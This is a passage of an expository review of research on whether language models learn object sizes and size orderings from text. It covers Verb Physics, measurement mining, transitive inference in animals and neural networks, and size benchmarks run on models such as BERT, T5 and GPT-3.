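A link makes two variables likely to agree without forcing them to. If the pair has the value "bigger", the link gives a weight of 0.7 to "bigger" for the frame, 0.1 to "about equal" and 0.2 to "smaller". The weights are 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 if the pair is "about equal", and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 if it is "smaller". The following example uses these weights but leaves out most of the network:

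1. Crowd workers have labelled a person as bigger than a basketball. The system allows for some doubt, so the pair starts with 0.7 for "bigger", 0.1 for "about equal" and 0.2 for "smaller".
2. The text contains "person threw basketball", so a link joins this pair to the frame "x threw y". The support it sends for "bigger" is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.545. The same calculation gives 0.16 for "about equal" and 0.295 for "smaller".
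3. Suppose the workers have also labelled a person as bigger than a stone, and the text contains "person threw stone". This pair sends the same three numbers. The frame multiplies the two sets together and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.73, 0.06 and 0.21.
4. Nobody has labelled a person and a snowball, but the text contains "person threw snowball". The frame passes its belief along this link, and the new pair gets 0.53, 0.18 and 0.29.

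The system now gives the right answer a slightly higher probability, even though it has no label for this pair. Evidence weakens with each link, so one frame is rarely enough, but if three frames sent the snowball pair the same numbers, the probability of "bigger" would rise to 0.84. The variables keep exchanging these messages. Each message leaves out what its recipient sent, so a label can't come straight back over the same link and count as new evidence. In the full system, a classifier that uses word embeddings also gives each variable an initial estimate.

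The method assumes that a frame always has the same implication, which is often untrue. In "she stopped the fly with a jar", the fly is lighter than the jar, but in "she stopped the car with the brake", the car is heavier than the brake. Metaphors are also a problem, because "x contained y" can be about a forest fire or a revolution.

### Results, and how much people had supplied

Forbes and Choi ran two tests, one predicting the relation for new frames and the other for new object pairs. In each test, the system had human labels for about 5% of the kind of item it was predicting, and for either about 5% or about 20% of the other kind. The table gives accuracy on the test items for three of the five quantities.

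| Task | Always the most common answer | Embeddings only | Network, 5% of the other kind labelled | Network, 20% of the other kind labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, size | 35% | 55% | 55% | 74% |
| Frames, weight | 35% | 55% | 55% | 71% |
| Frames, speed | 88% | 88% | 89% | 87% |
| Pairs, size | 51% | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| Pairs, weight | 55% | 67% | 70% | 76% |
| Pairs, speed | 50% | 63% | 60% | 61% |

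The best result for size on frames, 74% against 55% for embeddings, is weaker evidence for the verb route than it looks, because the network reached it only with the larger set of pair labels, 733 instead of 183. With 5% of both kinds of label, the network did no better than the embeddings on the test. It had scored 71% against their 62% during development, but Forbes and Choi had used the development items to choose which links to include. Verb Physics therefore did not learn from text alone. People supplied some of the answers and, through the development items, influenced which links the network included.

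The jump from 55% to 74% is still evidence that people use a given verb with pairs of objects that tend to have the same order. The extra labels compared objects, such as a person and a basketball, while the system had to predict what verbs imply. Only links drawn from text connected the two, so the labels could not have helped without this pattern. Some of the gain may instead come from Forbes and Choi tuning the two versions of the network separately.

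For object pairs, the benefit was small, and a simpler method soon did better. Yang, Birnbaum and colleagues (2018) used the same data without frames in *Extracting Commonsense Properties from Embeddings with Limited Human Guidance*. They trained a small network to compare the embeddings of two objects with those of "big" and "small", and it judged size correctly for 80% of the test pairs. When they gave it labels only for the other four quantities and none for size, it still reached 74%. Their method in effect gives each object a single score. For smallness, a restaurant scored 0.08, a lung 1.18 and a pair of scissors 14.49. Embeddings trained on ordinary text evidently already contained much of what Verb Physics obtained from its frames, and later results on animals by Grand and colleagues also suggest this.

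All these scores depend on data with serious faults. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, examined 100 of the comparisons and judged that 47 made no sense, such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They asked trained workers to relabel 7,322 of the items and had to discard 59.5%, because the objects were not comparable or the workers disagreed. About 96% of the test items also included an object from the training items, so a system could learn from the labels that houses are big and then get most questions about houses right. When the training and test items shared no objects, the accuracy of the best existing method across all five quantities fell from 76% to about 70%.

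### Sizes from stated measurements

Two other systems used stated measurements, the first route in the table, and needed no labelled comparisons for training. With measurements, a system can compare two objects even if they never appear together in the text. For example, it can take the height of a giraffe from one page and the length of a watermelon from another.

Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016), in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, tested this idea on 486 pairs drawn from 41 objects, keeping only comparisons that people found obvious and agreed on. For a language-only baseline, they rebuilt earlier methods that send a search engine patterns such as "[object] is * [unit] tall" and collect the numbers. The baseline was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One known problem with such searches is that they can underestimate the size of cars, because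 people give the size of toy cars more often than that of real ones.

Their own text-only version used the same kind of search but reached 75.3%. The main change was to use the logarithms of sizes. The earlier methods assumed that sizes follow a bell curve, so if apples average 5 cm, an apple of 0 cm is as likely as one of 10 cm. On a logarithmic scale, half the usual size is as likely as double, which is more realistic and makes extreme numbers less damaging.

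The system then calculates the probability that one object is bigger from the gap between the two averages and the spread of the measurements. Suppose the measurements for a sofa centre on 200 cm and those for a cat on 50 cm, and the logarithms of both have a standard deviation of 1. The gap is ln 200 − ln 50, or 1.39. Dividing this by the combined spread, √(1² + 1²), gives 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of about 84% that the sofa is bigger. If the text were less noisy, the spread would be smaller and the probability higher.

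Bagherinezhad and colleagues also estimated relative sizes from photographs in which two objects appeared together, correcting for their distance from the camera. Images alone gave 78.4% accuracy, and text and images together gave 83.5%. They concluded that text and images complement each other, which was true of the text they had collected.

Elazar and colleagues did better three years later with text alone. Their program searched billions of English web pages for measurements and linked each one it recognised to the words nearby. It then compared two objects by the medians of their measurements. It was right on 87.7% of the same 486 pairs when it counted only words within ten words of a measurement.

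The method is crude, since a number near a word may have nothing to do with it. In Elazar and colleagues' data, the average temperature of Turkey is 58.8°C, presumably because some of the numbers come from recipes for turkey. There are also new forms of reporting bias. Alfalfa comes out heavier than a watermelon because people write about whole harvests of alfalfa, measured in tonnes. But with enough pages, most such errors don't change which of two very different objects has the larger median.

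None of these three systems was a language model that could answer a question, and nobody today would compare sizes by building a network of hand-picked verbs. The systems are still useful as evidence that text contains information about sizes. Bagherinezhad and colleagues scored 12 percentage points higher than the earlier methods by making better use of the same kind of search results, and Elazar and colleagues gained another 12 by collecting far more measurements. The first method therefore scored low because of how it worked, and missing information in text does not explain a language model's failure at such comparisons.

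That conclusion is safest for pairs that differ as much as an elephant and a butterfly. Elazar and colleagues also built a harder test, which compared things in the same category by speed, length or weight. Their program got 62% of these pairs right, and the method of Yang and colleagues got 57%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%.

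## From neighbouring comparisons to a complete order

Suppose a text implies that a suitcase is bigger than a trophy and that a wardrobe is bigger than a suitcase, but never mentions a trophy and a wardrobe together. Verb Physics used links built by its designers to pass evidence between pairs like these. A neural network starts without such links. If it memorised each comparison in the text separately, it could get them all right but would have no basis for comparing the trophy and the wardrobe. Yet many networks trained only on neighbouring pairs also get distant pairs right, and some fairly simple mathematics explains why.

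### Transitive inference in people and animals

In psychology, transitive inference means concluding that A > C from A > B and B > C. Early verbal tests suggested that young children could not do it. *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* recounts a later study in which children under seven, given proper training and feedback on an order of five items, A to E, could work out that B > D. This pair is the fairest test because B and D each win one comparison and lose one in training, whereas a child could answer questions about A or E just by remembering that A always wins and E always loses. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, list primates, birds, rodents and insects among the animals that also make transitive inferences.

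There are two main explanations of how they do it. A subject might step through the comparisons one at a time, from B > C and C > D to B > D. Or training might arrange the items along a line in memory, so that the subject only has to compare two positions. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* points out that these explanations predict opposite patterns of error. Stepping through a longer chain gives more chances for error, whereas items far apart on a line are easier to distinguish. Experiments have generally found that accuracy rises with the distance between items, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

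Animals might instead choose whichever item has earned them the most rewards. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* describes an experiment in which monkeys learned an order of seven items, A to G. They first saw only F and G, so F had already earned them many rewards when the next phase began. In that phase, they still chose items ranked above F over F more often than chance, although by then they were also getting feedback on those pairs.

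The distance effect also appears when people compare things they already know. *Zero as a semantic boundary* describes an experiment by Moyer and Landauer in which adults chose the larger of two digits faster and more accurately when the digits were further apart. Holyoak (1977), in *The Form of Analog Size Information in Memory*, reports that Moyer later found the same effect with animal names. People took less time to decide that a horse is bigger than a roach than to decide that it is bigger than a sheep. Holyoak tested whether people do this by comparing mental pictures. Picturing one object at its normal size beforehand helped people who were told to use imagery, but did not significantly help people who could compare the objects however they liked. People can apparently compare sizes using something more abstract than a picture, and a text-only model might do so too.

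### One score for each item

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a simple kind of network and show that its output for a pair of items has two parts:

output for (A, B) = score of A − score of B + memorised entry for (A, B)

A positive output means that A is bigger. The scores belong to single items and the entries to particular pairs. Either part could fit the training pairs on its own, but training usually includes a penalty on the squares of the weights, and squaring makes it cheaper to use both. If one part produces an output of 1 alone, the cost is 1² = 1. If each part produces half, the cost is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. (The exact split depends on the network.)

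The network may have partly memorised its training pairs, but the memorised entry for a new pair is zero, so the scores decide the answer. A network that could respond only to whole pairs would have no scores and could not generalise. Answers based only on scores can never contradict each other, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C.

The penalty also determines how the scores are spaced. Suppose that training requires each item to score at least a fixed margin γ above the one before it, and that the penalty then selects the scores with the smallest sum of squares. For *N* items with scores *s*₁ to *s*_N, from smallest to largest, the following identity holds:

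*N* · Σ*s*² − (Σ*s*)² = the sum of (*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)² over all pairs

The proof that the gaps must be equal takes three steps:

1. Neighbours differ by at least γ, so items *k* places apart differ by at least *k*γ. The right-hand side is therefore smallest when every gap is exactly γ.
2. The left-hand side is never more than *N* · Σ*s*², and it equals *N* · Σ*s*² only when the scores add up to zero.
3. So Σ*s*² cannot be less than the smallest possible right-hand side divided by *N*. It reaches that minimum only when every gap is γ and the scores are centred on zero.

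Five items form four pairs one place apart, three pairs two apart, two pairs three apart and one pair four apart. With a margin of 1, the squared differences between their scores add up to at least 4 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 16 = 50, so Σ*s*² is at least 10. The scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give exactly 10.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a different argument for equal spacing and extends the result to embeddings. If a network computes each item's score from its position along one direction in the embeddings, any part of an embedding that points in another direction adds to the penalty without improving an answer. The solution with the smallest penalty therefore puts all the items on a single line.

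### A worked example with five animals

Networks seldom train with a fixed margin. More often they turn the difference between two scores into a probability, and the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer shrinks gradually as the difference grows. For example, a model might score a mouse, a cat, a dog, a horse and an elephant by size, training only on the four neighbouring pairs. If the larger animal scores *d* above the smaller, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), and the loss for that pair is its negative logarithm. Training minimises the sum of the four losses plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores.

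The minimum is at scores of about −2.15 for the mouse, −0.85 for the cat, 0 for the dog, 0.85 for the horse and 2.15 for the elephant.

| Pair | In training? | Difference in scores | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Yes | 0.85 | 70% |
| Mouse and cat | Yes | 1.30 | 79% |
| Cat and horse | No | 1.70 | 85% |
| Mouse and dog | No | 2.15 | 90% |
| Mouse and horse | No | 3.00 | 95% |
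| Mouse and elephant | No | 4.30 | 99% |

The model assigns higher confidence to every unseen pair than to any pair it trained on. This is the symbolic distance effect. It occurs because the model compares two items by subtracting their scores, and the differences between neighbours add up across the order.

The gaps at the ends are wider than those in the middle because widening them adds less to the penalty. Widening the gap between the mouse and the cat moves only the mouse, whereas moving the cat further from the dog also pushes the mouse outward, which raises the penalty on both animals. Singh's networks also stretched their lines at the ends. The gradual loss is a more likely cause than the fixed-margin problem, to which Singh attributes the stretching because end items appear in one training pair and the others in two. Singh's explanation cannot be right, because the proof gives equal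 gaps in exactly that situation.

The scores give only the order of the animals, since training included no information about how much bigger one was than another. A model can therefore show a distance effect without representing how big any animal is. People seem to use more than rank. Holyoak cites work by Moyer and Bayer with artificial materials, in which decision times depended on the difference in magnitude as well as the number of places between two items.

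### How reliably networks find the order

Kay and colleagues tested this on several kinds of network. They represented each of seven items by a list of 100 random numbers, which carried no information about the item's rank, and trained only on neighbouring pairs. All 100 of their logistic regressions, which work much like the example above, and all 100 of their simple neural networks got every unseen pair right. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) gets a similar result from ordinary least-squares fitting. The method has no built-in assumptions about order, but it produces a rank for each item, compares items by subtraction and shows the distance effect.

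Recurrent networks, which received the two items one after the other and had to store the first, were less reliable. The results below are for 200 networks of each kind, all of which got every training pair right.

| Training conditions | All connections trainable | Only internal connections trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalties | 200 generalised fully | 200 |
| Weak penalties, same starting weights | 200 | 181 |
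| No penalties, larger starting weights | 192 | 110 |
| No penalties, largest starting weights | 162 | 65 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the penalties, and the difference between them is modest. Many networks generalised with no penalty. One likely reason is that training from small starting weights tends to end at small weights anyway, and the last two rows fit this explanation.

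However, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) found in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that networks generalised poorly on this task when they substantially reshaped their internal features during training, which often helps on other tasks. The argument from scores and penalties works best when the features stay roughly fixed, so it may apply less well to large language models, which learn their own features.

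Singh's study, from June 2026, used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers had a single layer and about 50,000 weights, and learned orders of 10, 15 or 20 items from neighbouring pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs rose almost at once, while accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the embeddings gathered along a line. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on the line and its true rank reached 0.96. The line never formed without a penalty on the weights.

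The ability then faded as training continued. Singh reports the results from the point when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, so they show the networks' best performance rather than their final performance. The training pairs alone would not have been enough to tell when to stop training.

### Orders learned in training and orders given in a prompt

A language model can learn an order in its weights during training or get it from its prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, compared these two sources using small transformers and images of seven handwritten characters.

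In the first condition, the characters kept the same order throughout training, and the prompt contained only irrelevant pairs. In the second, each example had a new order, and the prompt listed every neighbouring pair with its answer, followed by a question about one of them. Geerts and colleagues then tested models from both conditions on distant pairs. They also tried two other ways of training a model to use the prompt.

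| Training | Correct on distant pairs? | Easier with distance? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, questions about neighbours | Yes | Yes |
| New order in each prompt, questions about neighbours | Only if a pair included an end item | No |
| New order in each prompt, questions about distant pairs too | Yes | No |
| Regression problems in the prompt, no orders | Yes | Yes |

In the second condition, the model had learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. This works for every training question but not for a pair the prompt does not list. The model could handle end items because they appear with only one partner. Either of the first two models could have succeeded in training without learning an order, but only the one that stored the answers in its weights learned one.

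In the regression problems, the model saw several inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. It had to work out from the prompt how much each part of an input contributed to the output, which is close to giving each item a score. Geerts and colleagues found that the model made transitive inferences without further training.

They also gave larger models, including versions of Google's Gemini and Gemma, lists of comparisons among 20 items and required a yes-or-no answer without written reasoning. The models did better when the list matched real sizes than when it contradicted them. In every model but the smallest, asking it to imagine the items on a number line worked better than asking it to imagine a circle. This advantage was largest when the list contradicted real sizes and stored knowledge was therefore no help.

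Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested people and models on similar problems. Forty people learned which of seven pictures imaginary aliens preferred, seeing only pairs that were neighbours in the order. When they later answered from memory, they were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the order. When they saw new pictures with the comparisons still on the screen, they were less accurate and slower on pairs that were further apart. Both explanations of transitive inference therefore seem to be right, for different situations. People compare positions when they have learned an order and step through the comparisons when the order is new.

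In a second experiment, each question gave eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", in a scrambled sequence. Accuracy rose with distance for the 49 people whose statements were true, but fell for the 50 whose statements followed a shuffled order. People with true statements could answer from what they already knew.

Large language models mostly showed the same reversal. Russin and colleagues asked them about familiar quantities, such as the body mass of animals and the population of countries, and about invented orders of people by height, for which the prompt gave the comparisons. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar quantities and fell with distance for the invented orders. The models did better on the invented orders when they could write out their reasoning, and 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for distant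 pairs. Earlier studies reported the ordinary distance effect even for orders given in a prompt, so the reversal may depend on the models or the form of the question.

If a model answers a question about a trophy and a wardrobe directly, a distance effect thus suggests that it is comparing stored positions rather than reasoning through a chain. Sizes are also well suited to storage because they vary little between texts. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders were much more common than the rest, the networks stored those few, but when all were equally common, they learned to read the order from the prompt instead. The networks stored orders less well when several conflicted over the same items than when they involved separate items. Everyday objects have such conflicts. A beach ball is bigger than a brick but lighter, so a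 language model has to keep size and weight separate.

### Signs of a line in trained language models

These results make it plausible that a language model has a line for size, but they don't locate it. Singh looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using the digits 0 to 9, the months and a list of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". For each set, Singh found the directions along which the model's activations varied most and checked whether positions along any of them matched the true order.

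The size adjectives fell into a recognisable order, with the words for small things at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. For digits, the correlation with the true order was about 0.81. Singh calls the digits the cleanest case in one passage and the sizes the cleanest in another. For months, the correlation was only 0.41, which Singh attributes to the calendar being a circle. But taking the best of three directions gives an expected correlation of about 0.4 even for twelve items in random order, so the result for months is not evidence of a line or a circle.

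Singh tested one model on a short list of words, and the evidence is correlational because Singh did not change the activations. The adjectives also name sizes rather than objects, so a model could place "enormous" beyond "big" without being able to rank a suitcase by size. Singh also did not find one general direction for order, since the directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly at right angles to one another.

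Russin and colleagues did intervene, in the larger model Qwen3-32B. They found the direction that encoded the rank of US states by population and erased it from the activations at every layer. The model's direct answers about the states became less accurate, but its answers did not when it first reasoned in writing from comparisons in the prompt. Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and disabling 32 of the model's 4,096 heads roughly reversed this pattern. The model therefore used the stored order when it answered directly. Nobody in these studies ran the same test on object sizes.

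### Clean lists and ordinary text

Most of these networks trained on clean data. Each example stated which two items to compare and which was greater, the answers were correct, and the pairs formed one unbroken chain. Ordinary text provides none of this. Its comparisons are often implicit, as in verbs like "entered", and its sentences about size aren't labelled as such for a language model.

Occasional errors may be the smallest problem. If 10% of the labels for each neighbouring pair of animals in the worked example were reversed, the scores would move closer together but stay in the right order. The probability of the right answer would fall from 85% to 80% for the cat and the horse, and from 99% to 97% for the mouse and the elephant. Real learners may cope less well. *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* describes pigeons that failed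 to learn an order when the rewards were probabilistic.

An error does more damage when the training text repeats it consistently. Cheng and Lippl trained language models with 1 to 4 billion weights on results between invented sports teams. When the results put nine teams in a consistent order, the models successfully inferred the results they hadn't seen. Cheng and Lippl then added one exception, in which the sixth team beat the fourth. The models still did well when both teams in a pair were above the exception or both were below it, but some became systematically wrong about pairs on opposite sides of it.

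Their theory explains this. Team 4 beats team 5, team 5 beats team 6, and team 6 beats team 4, so no set of scores can fit all three results. The network has to memorise part of the loop, and the way that adds least to the penalty on its weights distorts the nearby scores, lowering team 3's and raising team 7's. If the distortion is large enough, the network predicts that team 7 would beat team 3, though nothing in the training data supports this. A stronger penalty makes this mistake more likely, although the same kind of penalty is what favours a consistent order in the first place. In ordinary text, a false comparison would usually compete with true ones about the same objects, so this experiment is probably harsher than most of what a language model encounters.

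Missing comparisons can also produce confident errors. Suppose the text makes only two comparisons, one between the mouse and the cat and the other between the horse and the elephant. With the same loss as before, the penalty centres each pair's scores on zero, so the cat and the elephant each score about 1.06 and the mouse and the horse about −1.06. The model then gives an 89% probability that a cat is bigger than a horse. One more comparison, between the cat and the horse, would join the two pairs and put all four animals in order. Ordinary text has an advantage because it also relates things of very different sizes, as in a sentence about a man entering a house or a child picking up a coin. Many such sentences would connect separate parts of the order.

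## Tests of object size on trained language models

Since 2019, researchers have tested whether language models trained on ordinary text can tell which of two objects is bigger. Most of the models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest. The methods still matter because the same model could do well or badly depending on how researchers asked the question.

### Probes on early models

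In *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained probes on embeddings from GloVe, ELMo and BERT. GloVe gives every word one fixed list of numbers, while ELMo and BERT are language models that normally adjust a word's embedding to its sentence. The probes took only the embeddings of the two objects as input and were trained on about 100 of the size comparisons in Verb Physics. They got 80% to 82% of new comparisons right. A baseline that used only how often each object had been the bigger one in training got 66%.

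About 99% of the objects in that test had also appeared in training. For a harder test, Goel and colleagues used the 486 pairs from Bagherinezhad and colleagues, where only a third of the objects had appeared in training and guessing gives 50%. The probes scored 88% with GloVe, 89% with BERT and 91% with ELMo. Probes given only one object from each pair still scored 65% to 74%, because one object is often enough to guess the answer: a house is bigger than most things, and a butterfly is smaller. The full probes' additional accuracy must come from comparing the two objects.

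Goel and colleagues also found that the probes arranged the objects in a consistent order. This was guaranteed for their linear probes that subtract one embedding from the other. Such a probe computes *w* · (*a* − *b*), which equals *w* · *a* − *w* · *b*, so it gives each object a single score and compares objects by their scores. The scores were also mostly right for new objects, which is more informative because a consistent order can still be wrong. One of the orders from GloVe ranked a gate as larger than the world, and another ranked a room as larger than a house.

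### Filling in "larger" or "smaller"

A probe needs labelled examples, so people supply part of the answer. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) avoided this by having BERT and its successor RoBERTa fill in a hidden word, the task the models were trained on. They gave the models sentences such as "The size of a nail is usually much ___ than the size of a house" and checked whether "larger" or "smaller" was more probable. Random guessing would get 50% right.

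RoBERTa-Large scored 84%, and the other four models scored between 50% and 56%. RoBERTa had trained on ten times as much text as BERT. But RoBERTa-Base, a smaller version, scored 50%, and BERT-Large, about as big as RoBERTa-Large, scored 52%, so more text or more weights alone made little difference.

The other models may have learned more than their low scores suggest. Talmor and colleagues chose the wording that worked best on average, and a model might have learned the sizes but handle that wording badly. They therefore also trained the models on some examples. RoBERTa-Large rose to 91% and one version of BERT to 81%, but a baseline with no language model reached 74%, so much of BERT's improvement could have come from the examples. RoBERTa-Large did much worse when the researchers removed everything from the sentence except the two objects and the blank, which suggests that it had learned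 to use the sentence before the extra training.

### One pair, four questions

Talmor and colleagues printed RoBERTa-Large's answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, with each pair in both orders. The model got 47 of the 56 sentences right, or 84%. Each of the nine errors was in a different pair, so the model gave contradictory answers for nine pairs. In eight of these it chose "larger" in both orders, as when it chose "larger" for a house compared with an airplane and for an airplane compared with a house. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the score is 19 out of 28, or 68%, where guessing would give 25%.

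A fuller test also swaps the adjective, which gives four questions about each pair. The table shows how five imaginary respondents would answer them.

| Respondent | Is a suitcase bigger than a trophy? | Is a trophy bigger than a suitcase? | Is a suitcase smaller than a trophy? | Is a trophy smaller than a suitcase? | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the order | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4 |
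| Always says yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Treats "smaller" as "bigger" | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ignores which object comes first | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Has the order backwards | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

The three respondents that use shortcuts all score 50%, the same as guessing, but each fails a different check. A respondent that treats "smaller" as "bigger" passes when the objects swap places and fails when the adjective changes. One that ignores the order in which the objects are named does the opposite. A respondent that has the sizes backwards never contradicts itself. Only two of the 16 possible sets of answers are free of contradictions, so a random respondent would be consistent one time in eight and fully correct one time in sixteen.

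Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, give an example of a model ignoring which object is which. They had BERT complete a sentence in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because the trophy is too ___. BERT gave "small" a probability of 0.25, "big" 0.23 and "large" 0.17. They treat this as confusion about size, but "big" and "large" together have 0.40, which favours the right answer. When the sentence says the suitcase is too ___ instead, "big" and "large" together have 0.45 and "small" only 0.22, so BERT gives "too big" a higher probability than "too small" whichever object the sentence is about.

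### Animals, balloons and bricks

T5 is a text-only model that Google released in several sizes. Shi (2021), in *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World*, tested it on all 105 pairs of 15 animals, from a mosquito to an elephant. For each pair, Shi compared how well T5 predicted the word "smaller" in two sentences, such as "A cat is smaller than a bear" and "A bear is smaller than a cat". Shi counted T5 as right if it predicted the word better in the true sentence. A general preference for "smaller" cannot help, because the word appears in both sentences. Shi repeated the test with "larger" and "bigger".

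The smallest version of T5, with 60 million parameters, did no better on size comparisons than the 50% expected from guessing. The versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters did far better, and the results for object weight followed the same pattern. A shorter account of the research, also called *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World*, reports that the match with human judgments improved dramatically as the models grew. T5 also did better after a few introductory sentences about animals, including one that said they differ in size, so some of its errors came from how the test presented the question.

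For shape and colour, Shi used T5's predictions of adjectives such as "long" or "grey" to sort 30 animals into eight groups, then compared these with groups that people had made. The overlap was 70% for shape and 60% for colour, against about 40% by chance. Shi concluded that T5 had learned animals' shapes but had only limited knowledge of their colours. However, the difference between 70% and 60% is only three of the 30 animals, so the contrast between shape and colour is less certain than the one between small and large models.

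Animals rank in nearly the same order by size and by weight, so a model could pass both tests using a single scale for the two quantities. To check this, Shi chose 15 pairs in which the larger object is lighter, such as a balloon and a brick. The largest T5 was right about weight more often than chance, but right about size significantly less often than chance. It apparently tended to call the heavier object bigger.

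This result casts doubt on the animal scores, but most of the supposedly larger objects in the test are thin or flat, including a sheet of paper (compared with a knife), a flag (with a laptop) and a spider web (with an apple). They cover more area but may have less volume, so some of T5's "errors" are defensible. The balloon and the brick are a fairer pair, but 15 pairs are too few to analyze the fair ones separately.

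### "Is it bigger?" and "Which is bigger?"

By 2023, researchers could ask models questions in plain English. For *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) wrote 12,000 questions about 92 things, ranging from a proton to the universe. Half were yes-or-no questions, such as "Is A bigger than B?", and half asked which was bigger or smaller. They asked about every pair using both "bigger" and "smaller", so a model that always answered yes would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions. They also tested prompts that included the two sizes, either correctly or swapped.

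| Information in the prompt | GPT-3, yes or no | GPT-3, "which" | GPT-3.5, yes or no | GPT-3.5, "which" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 52% | 69% | 69% | 73% |
| True sizes | 73% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Swapped sizes | 42% | 25% | 38% | 29% |

GPT-3 scored 52% on yes-or-no questions, close to chance, but well above chance on "which" questions, even though both kinds require the same knowledge. Shu and colleagues also report a measure that averages performance on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". GPT-3's low result on this measure means that it gave mostly one of the two answers. It often answered wrongly and then gave a correct explanation. The 52% score is therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-3 knew about size, because it mostly reflects trouble choosing between "yes" and "no" before working anything out.

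People also make mistakes on these questions. On a sample of 100 questions, four people averaged 88% without looking anything up and 86% when they could, while ChatGPT scored 77%. Few people have a clear idea of the sizes of subatomic particles or distant astronomical objects, so POSQA would be a better guide to everyday knowledge if it reported scores for familiar objects, such as trophies and suitcases, separately from scores for objects such as protons.

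In the last row of the table, the prompt gave the sizes the wrong way round, and the models mostly followed it. Answering from the false sizes counts as an error, so GPT-3.5's score of 29% means it followed the prompt about 71% of the time. Shu and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on information in the prompt than on what they have stored. Another test from the same year found almost the opposite.

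### A house inside a light bulb

In *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023) gave models a sentence that implies a size order and asked which object was bigger in that situation. Some sentences agreed with common sense, such as "A key box contains a key". Others contradicted it, such as "A key box contains a monitor" or "A house is in an electric bulb". The dataset, CConS, has 1,112 sentences built from 139 templates. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

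Someone who answers from the sentence should do equally well on both kinds. Answering from memory instead should produce a high score on the first kind and a low score on the second, where each correct memory leads to a wrong answer. If the objects in both kinds are equally familiar, the two scores of someone answering from memory should average 50%. The gap between the scores therefore reflects reliance on memory, and the average shows how much the sentence helped.

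| | Sentence agrees with common sense | Sentence contradicts it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all sentences | 85.6% | 41.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3, sentences with "in" or "into" | 94.0% | 56.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3, other sentences | 78.8% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
| People, all sentences | 81.4% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

People scored about the same whether or not the sentence agreed with common sense, and their scores of around 80% suggest that some of the questions were unclear. GPT-3 scored higher than people when the sentence agreed with common sense, but its own score fell by 44 points when the sentence did not. With no sentence, GPT-3 was right 76.4% of the time. If it had relied only on memory, it would have scored about 76% when the sentence agreed with common sense and 24% when it did not, so GPT-3 did use the sentences, but not enough.

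Most of that use came from "in" and "into". When the order depended on other words, usually a verb, GPT-3 averaged 54%, barely more than memory alone would give. Sentences of this kind, such as "A refrigerator fills a bin", make the implicit comparisons that Verb Physics relied on. GPT-3 had much more trouble inferring an order from one new sentence than recalling one it had already learned. Such sentences may still have helped in training, where a model sees a great many of them and most imply the same order.

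GPT-3's poor score on contradictory sentences is some evidence that text can teach sizes. A model that had learned nothing about size would have scored about 50% on them. BERT scored almost exactly that on every version of the test, and Kondo and colleagues suggest that it had less common sense to mislead it. GPT-3 scored below 50% because it had learned that houses are bigger than light bulbs.

The results probably differ from POSQA's because the prompts gave the information differently. Shu and colleagues stated the false sizes as figures to compare, while Kondo and colleagues left the model to infer the order from an absurd event. Context can change a model's internal representation of an object in some cases. Vedantam (2023), in *Probing Language Models for Contextual Scale Understanding*, trained probes to predict objects' sizes from sentence embeddings and found that adding an adjective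 to the object shifted the encoded size. Models may find it harder to use that information when it conflicts with what they have learned.

### Taking memory out of the score

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed items that knowledge of particular objects cannot answer. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, for example:

- **Context 1:** The crate occupies more space than the ball.
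- **Context 2:** The ball occupies more space than the crate.
- **Target 1:** The crate is bigger than the ball.
- **Target 2:** The ball is bigger than the crate.

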